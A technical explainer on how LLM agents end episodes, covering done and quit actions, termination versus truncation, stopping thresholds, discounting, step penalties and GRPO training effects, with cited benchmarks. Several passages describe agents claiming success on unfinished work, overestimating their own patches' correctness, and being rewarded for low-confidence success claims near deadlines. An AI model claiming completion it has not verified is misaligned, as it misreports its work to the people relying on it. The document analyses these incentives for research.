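# Done actions in LLM agent loops: stopping, task success and unsolvable tasks

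## The agent loop and the ways an episode ends

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by taking an action, seeing the result and choosing the next action. Such agents repair software, fill in web forms and steer simulated robots through simulated houses. In many systems, the model ends an attempt by declaring the task finished with a special action, called a done action. The agent cannot act after that, so a half-repaired bug stays that way unless somebody starts a new attempt.

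### The loop

The harness is the program that runs the agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other LLM agents work in much the same way. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request to use a tool, for example to run a shell command, or a message for the user. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model has no direct access to files or web pages and works only from what the harness has put into the prompt.

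Anthropic gives an example in the documentation of its Agent SDK, a package for building agents on its Claude models. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file called `auth.ts`. In the first turn, Claude runs the test suite and three tests fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now". The harness ends the loop there because Claude has not requested a tool.

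The model's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has seen so far. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first observation to the end of the run. The budget is the limit on steps, tokens, money or time after which the harness ends the episode, even if the agent hasn't finished. The verifier is the program or judge that decides whether the agent accomplished the task.

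The test suite is a natural verifier for the `auth.ts` task, and Claude ran it in its third turn, but the basic loop didn't require it to. If Claude had written the same closing sentence after its first turn, with three tests failing, the loop would have ended the same way. The loop has no checks of its own at that point, though developers can add them.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, a paper on cheaper agents, write an episode as a sequence

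(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T, R),

with observations o, actions a and a single reward R at the end. In a game with a fixed number of moves, T is given. Where the agent has a done action, the policy chooses T along with everything else.

### What can end an episode

Sometimes the environment ends the episode. In BabyAI-Text, a grid world described in words, the agent follows instructions such as picking up one object and then going to another, and the simulator ends the episode as soon as the agent has satisfied the instruction. An environment can also end an episode on failure, as the survival game Crafter does when the player dies.

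The agent can end an episode with a done action. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the agent calls the `submit_answer` tool to declare the task complete.

The agent can also end an episode without claiming success, because of impossibility, risk or doubt. This is called a quit action. One kind is the infeasible declaration, which states that the task cannot be done. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIGIL, a benchmark for simulated household robots in which the agent must end each episode with a report. The report can carry the status `fail` (the agent cannot complete the task), `invalid` (the task is unsolvable or makes no sense) or `unsafe`. VIGIL does not really test all three, because `invalid` and `unsafe` are not the target answer in any of its 1,000 episodes.

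An episode can also end when it runs out of budget. Huang and colleagues set their limits on model calls at the point where further calls no longer meaningfully improved the success rate. Anthropic's package can cap turns or dollars. Spending can exceed the dollar cap by about the cost of one response, or more if subordinate agents are still running, because the harness receives the cost of a response only once the response arrives.

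Last, the harness may halt a run because something has gone wrong. Huang and colleagues cut off any attempt after 30 minutes of real time because the code their agents write can loop forever. VIGIL stops an agent that emits too many malformed actions. By contrast, when mini-swe-agent, a minimal coding agent, produces a badly formatted reply or a command that takes too long, the harness adds the error message to the conversation and carries on (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). Only a completion marker or a step or cost limit ends the run.

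How a run ends is separate from what the agent got done. The clearest example is an agent that finishes the task and then fails to stop.

| System | How the agent can end the episode | Other endings | If the agent finishes the task but never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Calls `submit_answer` | 100 model calls | Counts as success |
| BabyAI-Text | No means of its own | Simulator signals success; 30 model calls | Cannot happen |
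| Crafter | No means of its own | Death; 2,000 game actions | No effect: the score is the share of 22 achievements unlocked |
| VIGIL | Submits a report | 5 to 40 steps; 2 to 12 invalid actions, by task type | Counts as failure |
| Claude Agent SDK | Replies without a tool call | Turn or spending cap; crash | Error result, no closing message |

The first three rows follow the set-up of Huang and colleagues. In ScienceWorld, they judge success only by the simulator's internal score, so an agent that completes the experiment but keeps going until its hundredth call still passes, though it wastes some tokens. The same behaviour counts as a failure in VIGIL. In the `auth.ts` case, a cap of three turns would have produced a repaired file and three passing tests, but the result would have been labelled `error_max_turns`. Success rates from systems with different rules for ending and scoring an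 episode therefore do not measure quite the same ability.

### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning conventionally distinguishes two ways an episode can end, termination and truncation. Gymnasium is a widely used library of training environments, and its documentation page *Handling Time Limits* defines termination as reaching an end state that is part of the task, such as success, failure or a robot falling over. Truncation is a cut-off from outside the task, typically a time limit imposed for convenience.

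The distinction matters because many training methods estimate how much reward is still to come. Let Q(o, a) be the estimated future reward for taking action a after observation o, and let γ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. After a step that earned reward r_t, the training target is

- r_t, if the episode terminated;
- r_t + γ · max_a Q(o_{t+1}, a), if it was truncated or is still running.

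A terminal state has a future value of zero because the episode cannot continue from it. A truncated episode could have continued, so its training target should include the estimated value of continuing. Suppose the harness cuts off the `auth.ts` run after the second turn, when Claude has read both files and is one edit away from the fix. If the estimated value of continuing is 0.8, γ = 0.9 and there has been no reward so far, the correct target is 0.72. Code that treats the cut-off as a terminal state uses 0 instead, which trains the model as if reading the right files had no value.

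This is an easy mistake to make, and for years the standard interface made it more likely. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned a single flag named `done` for both cases and gave the reason in a separate field. In July 2022, the library's maintainers checked the top four tutorials that Google returned for a common training method and found that only one handled the two cases correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. They replaced the flag with `terminated` and `truncated`, deliberately breaking old code so that users would have to notice the change.

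An agent's done action is a termination. The rules of the task make it final, and the agent loses any reward it might have collected by continuing, so the timing of the action matters. Running out of a budget can be either a termination or a truncation. If the limit is part of the task, it is a termination, and the agent's observations should include the time remaining. Otherwise, the policy can receive identical observations in two situations with quite different values. Huang and colleagues' 30-minute limit, which guards against runaway code, is a truncation. VIGIL's step limits are closer to being part of the task, since each episode's specification includes one and exhausting it counts as failure.

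### Four forms of the done action

The most direct way for a model to signal that it is done is to call a dedicated action, such as ScienceWorld's `submit_answer`. Because this action is listed as a tool alongside `pick_up` and `pour`, the model is very unlikely to call it for any other purpose.

An agent whose only tool is a command line can signal that it is done by printing a fixed string. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, documents a version for software-repair tasks that it copies from mini-swe-agent. The agent prints `COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT` followed by a patch, which lists its changes to the code, so it stops and submits its work in one step. According to Gulati, mini-swe-agent looks for the string at the start of a command's output, so a mention further down a log file doesn't end the episode. When the harness detects the string, it records the result as `Submitted`.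 Gulati describes this as successful completion, but the only condition is that the string is there.

Commercial coding agents mostly use the third form, a reply with no tool call. Claude's closing sentence in the `auth.ts` case is an example, and Codex works the same way. GitHub documents the same rule for its Copilot agent, where the model alone determines whether to continue and the surrounding software kit "does not control the loop". This design gives the model no extra action to learn, but it is ambiguous because, as Bolin points out, the message that ends a turn may be a follow-up question. This is harmless when a user is there to answer, since work then resumes. In an unattended run, the question ends the episode with the task undone, as would a reply in which the model announced its next edit but left out the tool call. The harness cannot distinguish either reply from a claim of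 completion without reading the text.

VIGIL's `report` action adds content that a program can check. It takes a short written justification and one of eight statuses: `success`, `fail`, `unsafe`, `invalid`, `on`, `off`, `open` or `closed`. The last four are for tasks in which the agent only has to look at something, such as a lamp, and report whether it is on, which a bare stop could not express. But an agent can now also fail by reporting the wrong status. One small robotics model, RoboBrain2.5-4B, met the world-state condition in 94.4% of these looking tasks but scored zero on them because it only ever reported `success` or `fail`.

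### Why designers make the agent stop

The requirement comes from research on robot navigation that predates today's LLM agents. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) released Room-to-Room, a collection of 21,567 written directions through scanned real buildings, such as to go up the stairs, turn right and stop next to the bed. Their agent had six actions: left, right, up, down, forward and stop. It succeeded if it ended the episode less than three metres from the goal. They considered stopping "a fundamental aspect of completing the task" because choosing to stop demonstrates understanding and frees the agent to start on something else at the goal. They acknowledged that recent work on navigation by vision alone had not trained agents to stop, so they also reported success under oracle stopping, which scores each episode as if the agent had stopped at the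 best moment.

A year later, a working group tried to set a standard for the whole field. Some researchers were ending episodes automatically, and counting them as successes, once the agent came close enough to its target. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) advised against this because an agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal". They first recommended a special action, which they suggested calling DONE. The evaluator should judge the agent's position when it emits DONE, even if it was better placed earlier, and should count an episode without DONE as a failure however close the agent came. In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to finding a named kind of object, such as a chair. Three of their four conditions for success concern where the agent is and what it can see. The other, which they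 called intentionality, is that the agent emits a stop action, indicating that it "believes" (their quotation marks) it has arrived.

A single well-placed stop is weak evidence that an agent understood its directions. One Room-to-Room baseline turns to a random heading, takes five steps forward and stops, without using images or directions. It succeeded in 13.2% of test episodes. Stops are evidence of understanding only if, across many episodes with different goals, the agent stops at the goal more often than a blind rule would. Position thresholds also add noise. Batra and colleagues note that one of two nearly identical paths can count as a success and the other as a failure because one ended just inside the limit and the other just outside.

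Chen and colleagues also point out that if the environment tells the agent its last action worked, the agent can report correctly just by repeating that. VIGIL therefore withholds all such signals and gives the agent only camera images. By this standard, the `auth.ts` task is an easy test of stopping, because the test suite's output shows whether the tests pass. The hard part is remembering to run the tests and knowing whether they cover what the user wanted.

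Many environments end the episode without a decision from the agent. Of ten earlier benchmarks for simulated robots that Chen and colleagues compare, four have a bare stop action and six leave the ending to the evaluator. BabyAI-Text, which Carta, Romac and colleagues introduced in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), works like those six. It wraps the older BabyAI grid world, where every instruction comes with a verifier that determines when the agent has carried it out, according to Minigrid's *BabyAI Environments*. The action list for one BabyAI level, Minigrid's *Go To Door*, still includes a leftover from another design, action 6, `done`, which is marked "Unused". The episode ends when the agent reaches the door or runs out of time, so the agent never has to judge whether it has arrived. The reward for success is 1 −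 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), which is higher when the agent takes fewer steps.

This simplification is sensible for BabyAI's purpose, which was research on how agents learn language from few examples, but it limits what a score can mean. Huang and colleagues raised an agent's success rate on one BabyAI-Text task from about 67% to nearly perfect by letting it build a library of reusable code. None of the remaining failures can be premature stops, because the agent had no way to stop early.

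## Why a premature done action earns zero, and when stopping pays

The simplest reward for an agent is binary and comes at the end of the episode, when a verifier checks the state of the environment and gives 1 if the goal holds and 0 if it doesn't. *EPO* (2025), a paper on training LLM agents, uses this reward for ScienceWorld and for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and gives zero for every turn before the last. The verifier often has no access to the agent's steps. *Veritas* (2026) uses a model to write verifiers for the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and each verifier must return pass or fail using only the files and settings that the agent left behind.

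If Claude ends the `auth.ts` episode after its first turn, with three tests failing, the verifier gives a reward of zero, because no later step can repair the file. By stopping early, Claude loses the continuation value, V, which is the reward it could have expected if it had kept working. If Claude fixes the file in 80% of such episodes when it continues, V is 0.8. In a run with no chance of success, V is 0, so stopping early loses no reward and saves some tokens. A success rate counts both cases as failures.

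### The stopping rule

Suppose the agent believes with probability p that the goal already holds, and that a wrong done action costs c. Stopping then earns 1 with probability p and −c with probability 1 − p, so the agent should stop when

p − (1 − p)c ≥ V, that is, p ≥ (V + c)/(1 + c).

With V = 0.6, the threshold for p is 0.60 if a wrong done action costs nothing and 0.73 if it costs 0.5. The penalty matters most when the agent has little to gain by continuing. At V = 0 it moves the threshold from 0 to 0.33, but at V = 0.9 only from 0.90 to 0.93. (Strictly, a penalty also lowers V a little, because a later done action can be wrong too.)

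Exams that penalize wrong answers are a familiar example of the case V = 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Putting c = t/(1 − t) and V = 0 into the inequality gives p ≥ t, so with a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is at least 75% confident. Unlike an exam candidate, an agent can usually do more work before it answers, which raises the threshold.

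Suppose an agent has p = 0.7 and no penalty, and five more steps of checking would fix 80% of the wrong cases without breaking any of the right ones. Continuing raises the expected value from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so the agent should continue even though it has probably finished.

The set-up so far gives the agent no positive reason to stop. As long as it can take one harmless step and emit the done action afterwards, V is at least as large as the value of stopping now. Stopping can be the better choice only if there is a time penalty, a deadline, or a risk that more editing breaks something that works. In the example, stopping at p = 0.7 is better only if the extra steps would break more than a third of the working repairs.

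### Discounting

With a discount factor γ below 1, a reward that arrives k steps later is worth γᵏ times as much. The table applies this discount to the same choice between stopping now and checking for five steps first. Its last column gives the value of p at which the two options are equally good.

| Discount per step | Value of continuing at p = 0.7 | Better choice at p = 0.7 | Stop once p reaches |
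|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.94 | Continue | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | Continue | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | Continue | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.56 | Stop | 0.54 |

At a discount of γ = 0.90, stopping early is optimal, even though 30% of episodes fail and the checks would have cut that to 6%. A model that learned to stop early would have learned its objective correctly, and the fault would lie in the choice of γ.

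*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) shows that the later stop is worthwhile only if the logarithm of the success probability rises by at least −log γ per extra step. In the example it rises by 0.059 per step, which is enough at γ = 0.95, where the required rise is 0.051, but not at 0.90, where it is 0.105. The break-even point is near 0.943. The paper's system applies the same arithmetic to when a model should stop thinking and choose its next action, a smaller decision than when to end an episode. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 43.0% of episodes with full reasoning. At γ = 0.99 it used 42% fewer reasoning tokens than with full reasoning and succeeded in 42.8%, and at 0.98 it used 55% fewer and succeeded in 40.3%.

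Whether discounting does harm depends on whether the quick policy is also the accurate one. In *GEM* (2025), a small model learned to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". Lower values of γ brought it closer to the optimum of about 5.6 turns, which only binary search achieves. Discounting does more harm on longer tasks. *ProCredit* (2026) describes it as a length tax: at γ = 0.95, each additional turn cuts the later reward credited to earlier turns by 5%, whether or not the additional turn was useful. Its discounted models used fewer turns but lost accuracy, mostly on medium and hard tasks.

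*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports shorter answers to maths questions at equal accuracy, but for each model and dataset it selected the discount factor γ that gave the shortest answers among those that had matched the undiscounted accuracy in training. When it varied γ freely on one model, smaller values reliably shortened the answers and could reduce accuracy. If the only aim is the highest probability of success, γ should be 1, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out for episodes that can end early. *EPO* uses γ = 1.

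### Step costs and partial credit

A designer can also subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each step. In the example, five steps of checking add 0.24 to the chance of success, so they are worth taking if the penalty is less than 0.048 per step.

A step penalty lowers the agent's return whether it succeeds or fails, while a discount lowers only the reward for success. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of finishing after ten more steps, with a penalty of 0.03 per step. Continuing is worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the agent does better to emit the done action immediately and receive zero, even though it knows the task is unfinished. With a discount of 0.95 per step instead of the penalty, continuing is worth 0.12, so the agent keeps trying. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may end its response prematurely to limit the accumulated penalty. It prefers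 discounting for that reason, but notes that discounting makes distant rewards less influential.

The problem is older than LLM agents. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses the term termination bias for an agent's tendency to end episodes as soon as possible when every step has a negative reward. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this bias with a three-state task. The agent can move between two of the states until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. It should stay if every step earns +1 and leave if every step earns −1, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending early scores well on the −1 version but badly on the +1 version.

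Costs also make it unsafe to look only one step ahead. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many tools to give an agent before it starts work, with a payoff equal to the value of the task minus λ times the total cost of the tools. Adding one more tool and then stopping is worthwhile when the expected gain in value, divided by the tool's cost, is at least λ. If the task has all-or-nothing value, the gain is the probability that this one tool completes the required set. The same rule can be applied to edits to a program, but it can make an agent stop too early. Suppose a task worth 1 needs two more edits, each of which costs 0.1 and is worthless alone. An agent that looks one edit ahead finds a cost and no gain, so it stops and earns zero, although making both edits would have earned 0.8. V therefore has to be the value of the best continuation of any length,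 which is how Feng and colleagues define it.

Partial credit changes the left side of the rule to the expected score of the current work, so the agent should stop when that score is at least V. If each of the two edits earns half the reward, the first gains 0.5 for a penalty of 0.1, and even the short-sighted agent makes it. But partial credit can also make submitting half-finished work better than continuing. Suppose the first edit is done, and an attempt at the second carries a penalty of 0.3 and succeeds 40% of the time. Under the binary reward, trying has an expected net reward of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, while stopping earns zero. With half credit already earned, trying lowers the expected net reward from 0.5 to 0.4, so the agent should stop.

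Even knowing p exactly does not settle any of these choices. Feng and colleagues compared two policies on a retail customer service benchmark. One was trained on the difference in payoff between stopping and the best continuation. The other predicted whether the current tools were sufficient and applied a threshold to that prediction. The payoff-trained policy did better in all ten combinations of tool ranking and cost, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in nine of them.

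### Deadlines

When an exhausted budget scores zero, V falls towards zero as the limit approaches. On the last step, if a wrong done action carries no penalty, an agent should emit one whenever p is above zero. Even an agent that puts its chance of having succeeded at 5% should claim success, because making no claim scores zero. VIGIL, by Chen and colleagues, scores a missing report as a failure, so every agent faces this incentive near the end of its steps. A penalty of 0.5 for a wrong claim would limit last-step claims to agents at least 33% sure they had succeeded.

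The right threshold therefore depends on how much time is left, and an agent can follow it only if it knows the time left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which a car sits in a queue nine places from an exit. Waiting moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode, and the only reward is for reaching the exit. An agent that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust its risk to the time and distance left. Agents that couldn't learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position. A done action at low confidence just before the deadline is the same sort of gamble as overtaking.

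Coding agents can have different turn limits in training and in use. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows 60 turns in training and 150 in evaluation, and counts a submission on the final turn as complete. A policy that learned to submit around turn 55 because the training limit was near would submit far too early in evaluation, with 95 turns left, unless it could tell the two limits apart.

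Scoring a cut-off as zero can distort training. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to repair scientific simulation code. The model made eight attempts at each repair, and training compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. An attempt that ran out of budget scored zero, usually below average, so training made everything the model had written in it less likely, including useful work. In one run the reward rose, then collapsed below its starting point, while the text per turn shrank to less than a third of its earlier length. Shorter turns made more attempts hit the turn limit, which worsened the problem. The remedy was to keep cut-off attempts in the group average but not train on their text. With this change, the reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.357 to 0.857 in one simulator and from 0.286 to 0.571 in another. Those tests were small, with 14 and 21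 tasks, and the prompts specified which line to repair.

A rising score can hide the same effect. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a maths model whose answers overran an 8,000-token limit about 40% of the time at the start of training. Accuracy rose over the first 100 steps mainly because fewer answers overran. Accuracy among completed answers fell sharply at first, so the model was learning to finish sooner before it learned to answer better. Some designers want models to learn to finish sooner. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, which gives zero to any response over a limit and tightens the limit each round.

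### Estimating V and p

An agent has to estimate both sides of the inequality, and many training methods learn V from experience. If the training code treats truncation (a run being cut off) as termination (a true end), the estimate of V is too low. This lowers the stopping threshold, so the agent stops too early.

The opposite mistake is to count future value after a done action. Suppose the agent emits done prematurely in a state where V = 0.8. The correct training target is 0, but code that treats the ending as a truncation, with γ = 0.9, uses 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which makes the done action look almost as good as finishing the task.

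Pardo and colleagues showed that the way training handles the end of an episode can change an agent's behaviour. Their agents moved around a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, with a penalty of 1 per move and at most three steps per episode. A standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. An agent that observed the remaining time stayed put in those cases, which is optimal if the task really ends at the limit. When training included the rewards expected after the cut-off, the agent always headed for the goal worth 50, which is optimal if the limit exists only for convenience. In a simulated hopping task, the same correction let an agent trained on 200-step episodes keep hopping for at least a million steps.

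Cutting off the value at a true end also means that nothing after it counts. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing car that will crash just past the finish line. If the race terminates at the line, the crash doesn't lower the driver's return. Likewise, a coding agent loses no reward if the server it restarted fails a minute after its done action.

Carrying values past a truncation also works for language models, at least on maths. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, trains on pieces of up to 8,000 tokens from responses that can run to 24,000. It assumes one more token would hardly change the value, so it reuses the last estimate at the cut. It can then update the model before the response is complete. The model scored 62% on a 2024 mathematics competition and needed 60% less training time than the standard method.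 According to *rl-triton* (2026), a library for these calculations, the next value in memory after a truncation belongs to a different episode, so the code must supply the continuation value separately.

Even with a good V, an agent stops too early if its p is too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a separate agent built on the same model how likely each patch was to be correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, whose true success rate was 35%, and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, whose true success rate was 22%. If V is 0.6 and a wrong done action carries no penalty, an estimate of 73% is high enough to stop, but stopping earns 0.35 on average and continuing would have earned 0.6. A penalty of 0.5 would raise the threshold for stopping to 0.73, which is still below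 Gemini's 77%.

Scaling the estimates down only partly solves the problem, because they were almost as high for wrong patches as for right ones. With lower estimates, an agent is more cautious about every patch but no better at telling which ones need more work. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but with GPT it lowered the estimates for right and wrong patches about equally.

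Estimating V is harder still, because it requires predicting what the agent would learn by continuing. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to decide when a medical interview had produced enough information for a diagnosis. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of stopping and continuing taught the model to stop as conversations grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said. It learned to stop after the informative answer only when the training data included pairs of conversations that differed in that one answer and called for opposite decisions.

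### A quit action with a fixed reward

So far the agent can only claim success or carry on. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, analyse a third choice for models that write out their reasoning before answering. At every token, the model can continue or emit a special quit token, which ends the response. The reward is

- 1 for a finished response with the right answer;
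- 0 for a finished response with a wrong answer;
- r⊥, a fixed number above 0 and no greater than 1, for quitting.

The quit reward r⊥ represents the value of the fallback, such as passing the question to a person or a stronger model. If the model quits on a fraction α of questions and answers a fraction S of the others correctly, its average reward is α·r⊥ + (1 − α)·S. (The general version also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model.)

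Suppose the model quits with probability q at some point in its response. If quitting earns r⊥ and continuing earns V on average, its expected reward there is q·r⊥ + (1 − q)·V. This is linear in q, so the best choice is always q = 0 or q = 1. The model should quit when V < r⊥ and otherwise continue. This rule is circular because V depends on whether the model will quit later. Davidov and colleagues avoid the circularity by using the value of the original model, which never quits.

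Given exact values, this rule provably does at least as well as the original model and at least as well as quitting every question at the start. It strictly beats the original model whenever that model can reach a point where V < r⊥. It also does at least as well as a single decision made before the response begins. A single decision at a later, fixed point can sometimes do better, because some responses recover after a drop in V that would have triggered the rule. The rule can gain at most r⊥ on each question the model quits immediately and, on each one it quits later, at most the largest change in V that a single token can cause.

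They also prove that the rule is optimal if the original model is optimal and there is no drift penalty. The result needs a change before it applies to agents. An optimal model that only writes text can reach a right answer from any point where one is still reachable, so V is always 0 or 1 and waiting gives no new information. An agent does get new information from its environment. Suppose V is 0.45 before the agent runs a test suite, the quit reward r⊥ is 0.5, and the tests are equally likely to raise V to 0.9 or drop it to 0. Under the rule, the agent quits now and earns 0.5. Running the tests and quitting only on bad news earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, before any deduction for running them. An agent should therefore compare r⊥ with a continuation value that includes the chance to quit later.

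Davidov and colleagues estimated V with a small network that predicts, from the model's internal activations at each token, whether the final answer will be right. They tested Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on school maths and competition problems. At every quit rate, the rule gave higher accuracy on the answered questions than every alternative they tried, and the gap was widest on the competition problems. Phi-3 normally solves 16% of those. When it quit on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, against 34% with the best alternative. Qwen's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, against 75% with the best alternative.

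Out of 100 competition problems, Phi-3 normally gets 16 right and 84 wrong. With the rule set to a 90% quit rate, it gets about 6 right and 4 wrong and quits on the other 90, including about 10 it would have solved. By the reward formula, this is better than never quitting only if r⊥ is above about 0.11. The network's estimates of V only have to rank responses correctly to hit a chosen quit rate, and the actual rate stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Acting on a stated value of r⊥ also requires accurate probabilities, and Davidov and colleagues found that the network's could be improved.

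An agent with both a done action and a quit action has three expected rewards to compare: p − (1 − p)c for claiming success, r⊥ for quitting and V for carrying on. On the last step it can't carry on, and claiming success beats quitting only if p > (r⊥ + c)/(1 + c). With a quit reward of 0.3 and no penalty for a wrong done action, that threshold is 30%, so the agent that gave itself a 5% chance of having succeeded now does better to quit.

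## How training rewards change when a model stops

LLM agents usually decide when to stop based on what they learned in training rather than by calculating p and V. Training makes some of the actions a model has tried more likely and others less likely. Whether it makes stopping early more or less likely depends on the reward and on what the training method compares each attempt with.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

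A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that went wrong, explains it step by step. The model makes several attempts at one task, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward R. The advantage of attempt i is the distance between its reward and the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

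Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in attempts with a negative advantage. It also limits how much one update can change these probabilities. All the attempts are at the same task, so their average reward accounts for its difficulty.

The done action shares the advantage of the attempt that contains it. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the `auth.ts` repair. One succeeds, one emits the done action after the first turn, and two do useful work but fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. Training makes the premature done action less likely, but it gives the same negative advantage to an attempt that found the bug and ran out of budget. If the other three attempts succeed, the one that stopped early has an advantage of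 −1.73.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so training does not discourage the premature done. It does so only when another attempt in the group succeeds, which is rare on hard tasks. A model that solves a task on 5% of its attempts will fail every attempt in 66% of groups of eight. A group in which every attempt succeeds also gives no signal, so training does not favor an attempt that ran the tests before stopping over one that guessed correctly.

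Verma trained a model for 156 steps on a task far too hard for it, and the reward stayed at exactly zero throughout. But a model can still learn when many groups are all-zero. In another of the book's runs, a 32-billion-parameter model had zero reward on 70% of steps and learned steadily from the rest.

### A step cost favours the fastest failure

With a step penalty, longer failed attempts earn less reward than shorter ones, instead of the same reward. The table shows four attempts of different lengths with a penalty of 0.01 per step, first when all of them fail and then when the longest one succeeds.

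| Steps | Reward, all fail | Advantage, all fail | Reward, longest succeeds | Advantage, longest succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.05 | +1.45 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| 20 | −0.20 | +0.29 | −0.20 | −0.61 |
| 30 | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.30 | −0.89 |
| 40 | −0.40 | −1.26 | +0.60 | +1.68 |

When all four attempts fail, training strongly reinforces the one that gave up after five steps and suppresses the one that worked longest, even if that one came closest to a repair. If one attempt succeeds, the five-step attempt's advantage becomes negative, but only −0.18. Training on a mix of these two groups would reinforce quitting after five steps whenever more than about 11% of the groups were all failures.

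Making the penalty per step smaller doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. A penalty of 0.0001 per step gives the five-step failure the same advantage of +1.45. One safeguard is to never divide by less than a set minimum, which is 0.1 in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). With that minimum, a penalty of 0.001 per step would give the five-step failure an advantage of only +0.19. The minimum makes no difference at a penalty of 0.01, because the standard deviation is already 0.13.

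### Two rewards for the same done action

Fan and colleagues also compared two ways to reward stopping in a controlled experiment. They used BAGEL, an open model that can both inspect and generate images, and gave it requests such as "a clock below a tv". The model draws an image and then enters a repair loop. In each round it comments on the current image and chooses either EDIT, with an instruction for a new version, or DONE, which returns the image unchanged. It can make at most three edits. In training, all 16 attempts in a group started from the same image, so a lucky first drawing could not give any attempt an advantage.

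The main reward starts from the verifier's score for the final image, adds credit for edits that improved it and subtracts a penalty for edits that made it worse. It also subtracts 0.5 if the model emits DONE on an image that the verifier rejects. A DONE on a correct image earns no extra reward. The alternative reward keeps the penalty for a wrong DONE, adds a bonus for a right one and subtracts 0.5 for editing an image that was already correct. Both training runs started from the same model, used the same prompts and random seed, and lasted 500 updates.

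The paper describes the difference as a change in the break-even confidence for stopping. Let p be the probability that the image is correct. Under the penalty alone, DONE loses 0.5 × (1 − p) on average and EDIT loses nothing, so the two are equal only at p = 1. The alternative reward lowers the break-even point to p = 0.5. These figures compare only the penalties on the two actions and omit the continuation value, which the stopping rule would add.

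With the bonus, the model learned to stop early. On GenEval, a benchmark of 553 image requests, 112 of its 116 final failures were incorrect images on which it had emitted DONE. Its accuracy was 79%, only three points below the 82% reached with the penalty alone. Most of the images it accepted too early would probably have been wrong after three edits as well, since the model trained with the penalty alone still failed on about 100 requests.

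The comparison covers one model in one domain, with one training run for each reward. The rewards differ in both the bonus for a correct DONE and the penalty for editing a correct image, and either difference could explain the result. If p is the probability that the image is correct, a bonus of 0.5 alone would offset the penalty for a wrong DONE at p = 0.5. The editing penalty alone would also make DONE and EDIT break even at p = 0.5, because the expected penalty would be 0.5 × (1 − p) for DONE and 0.5 × p for EDIT.

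The penalty also didn't teach the model when to stop. After 1,000 updates, the model trained with it used all three edits on every request. It repaired about 100 of the 154 images that started out wrong and broke about 35 of the 399 that started out right. Under oracle stopping, those 35 would have counted as successes, and the success rate would have been at least 90% instead of 84%.

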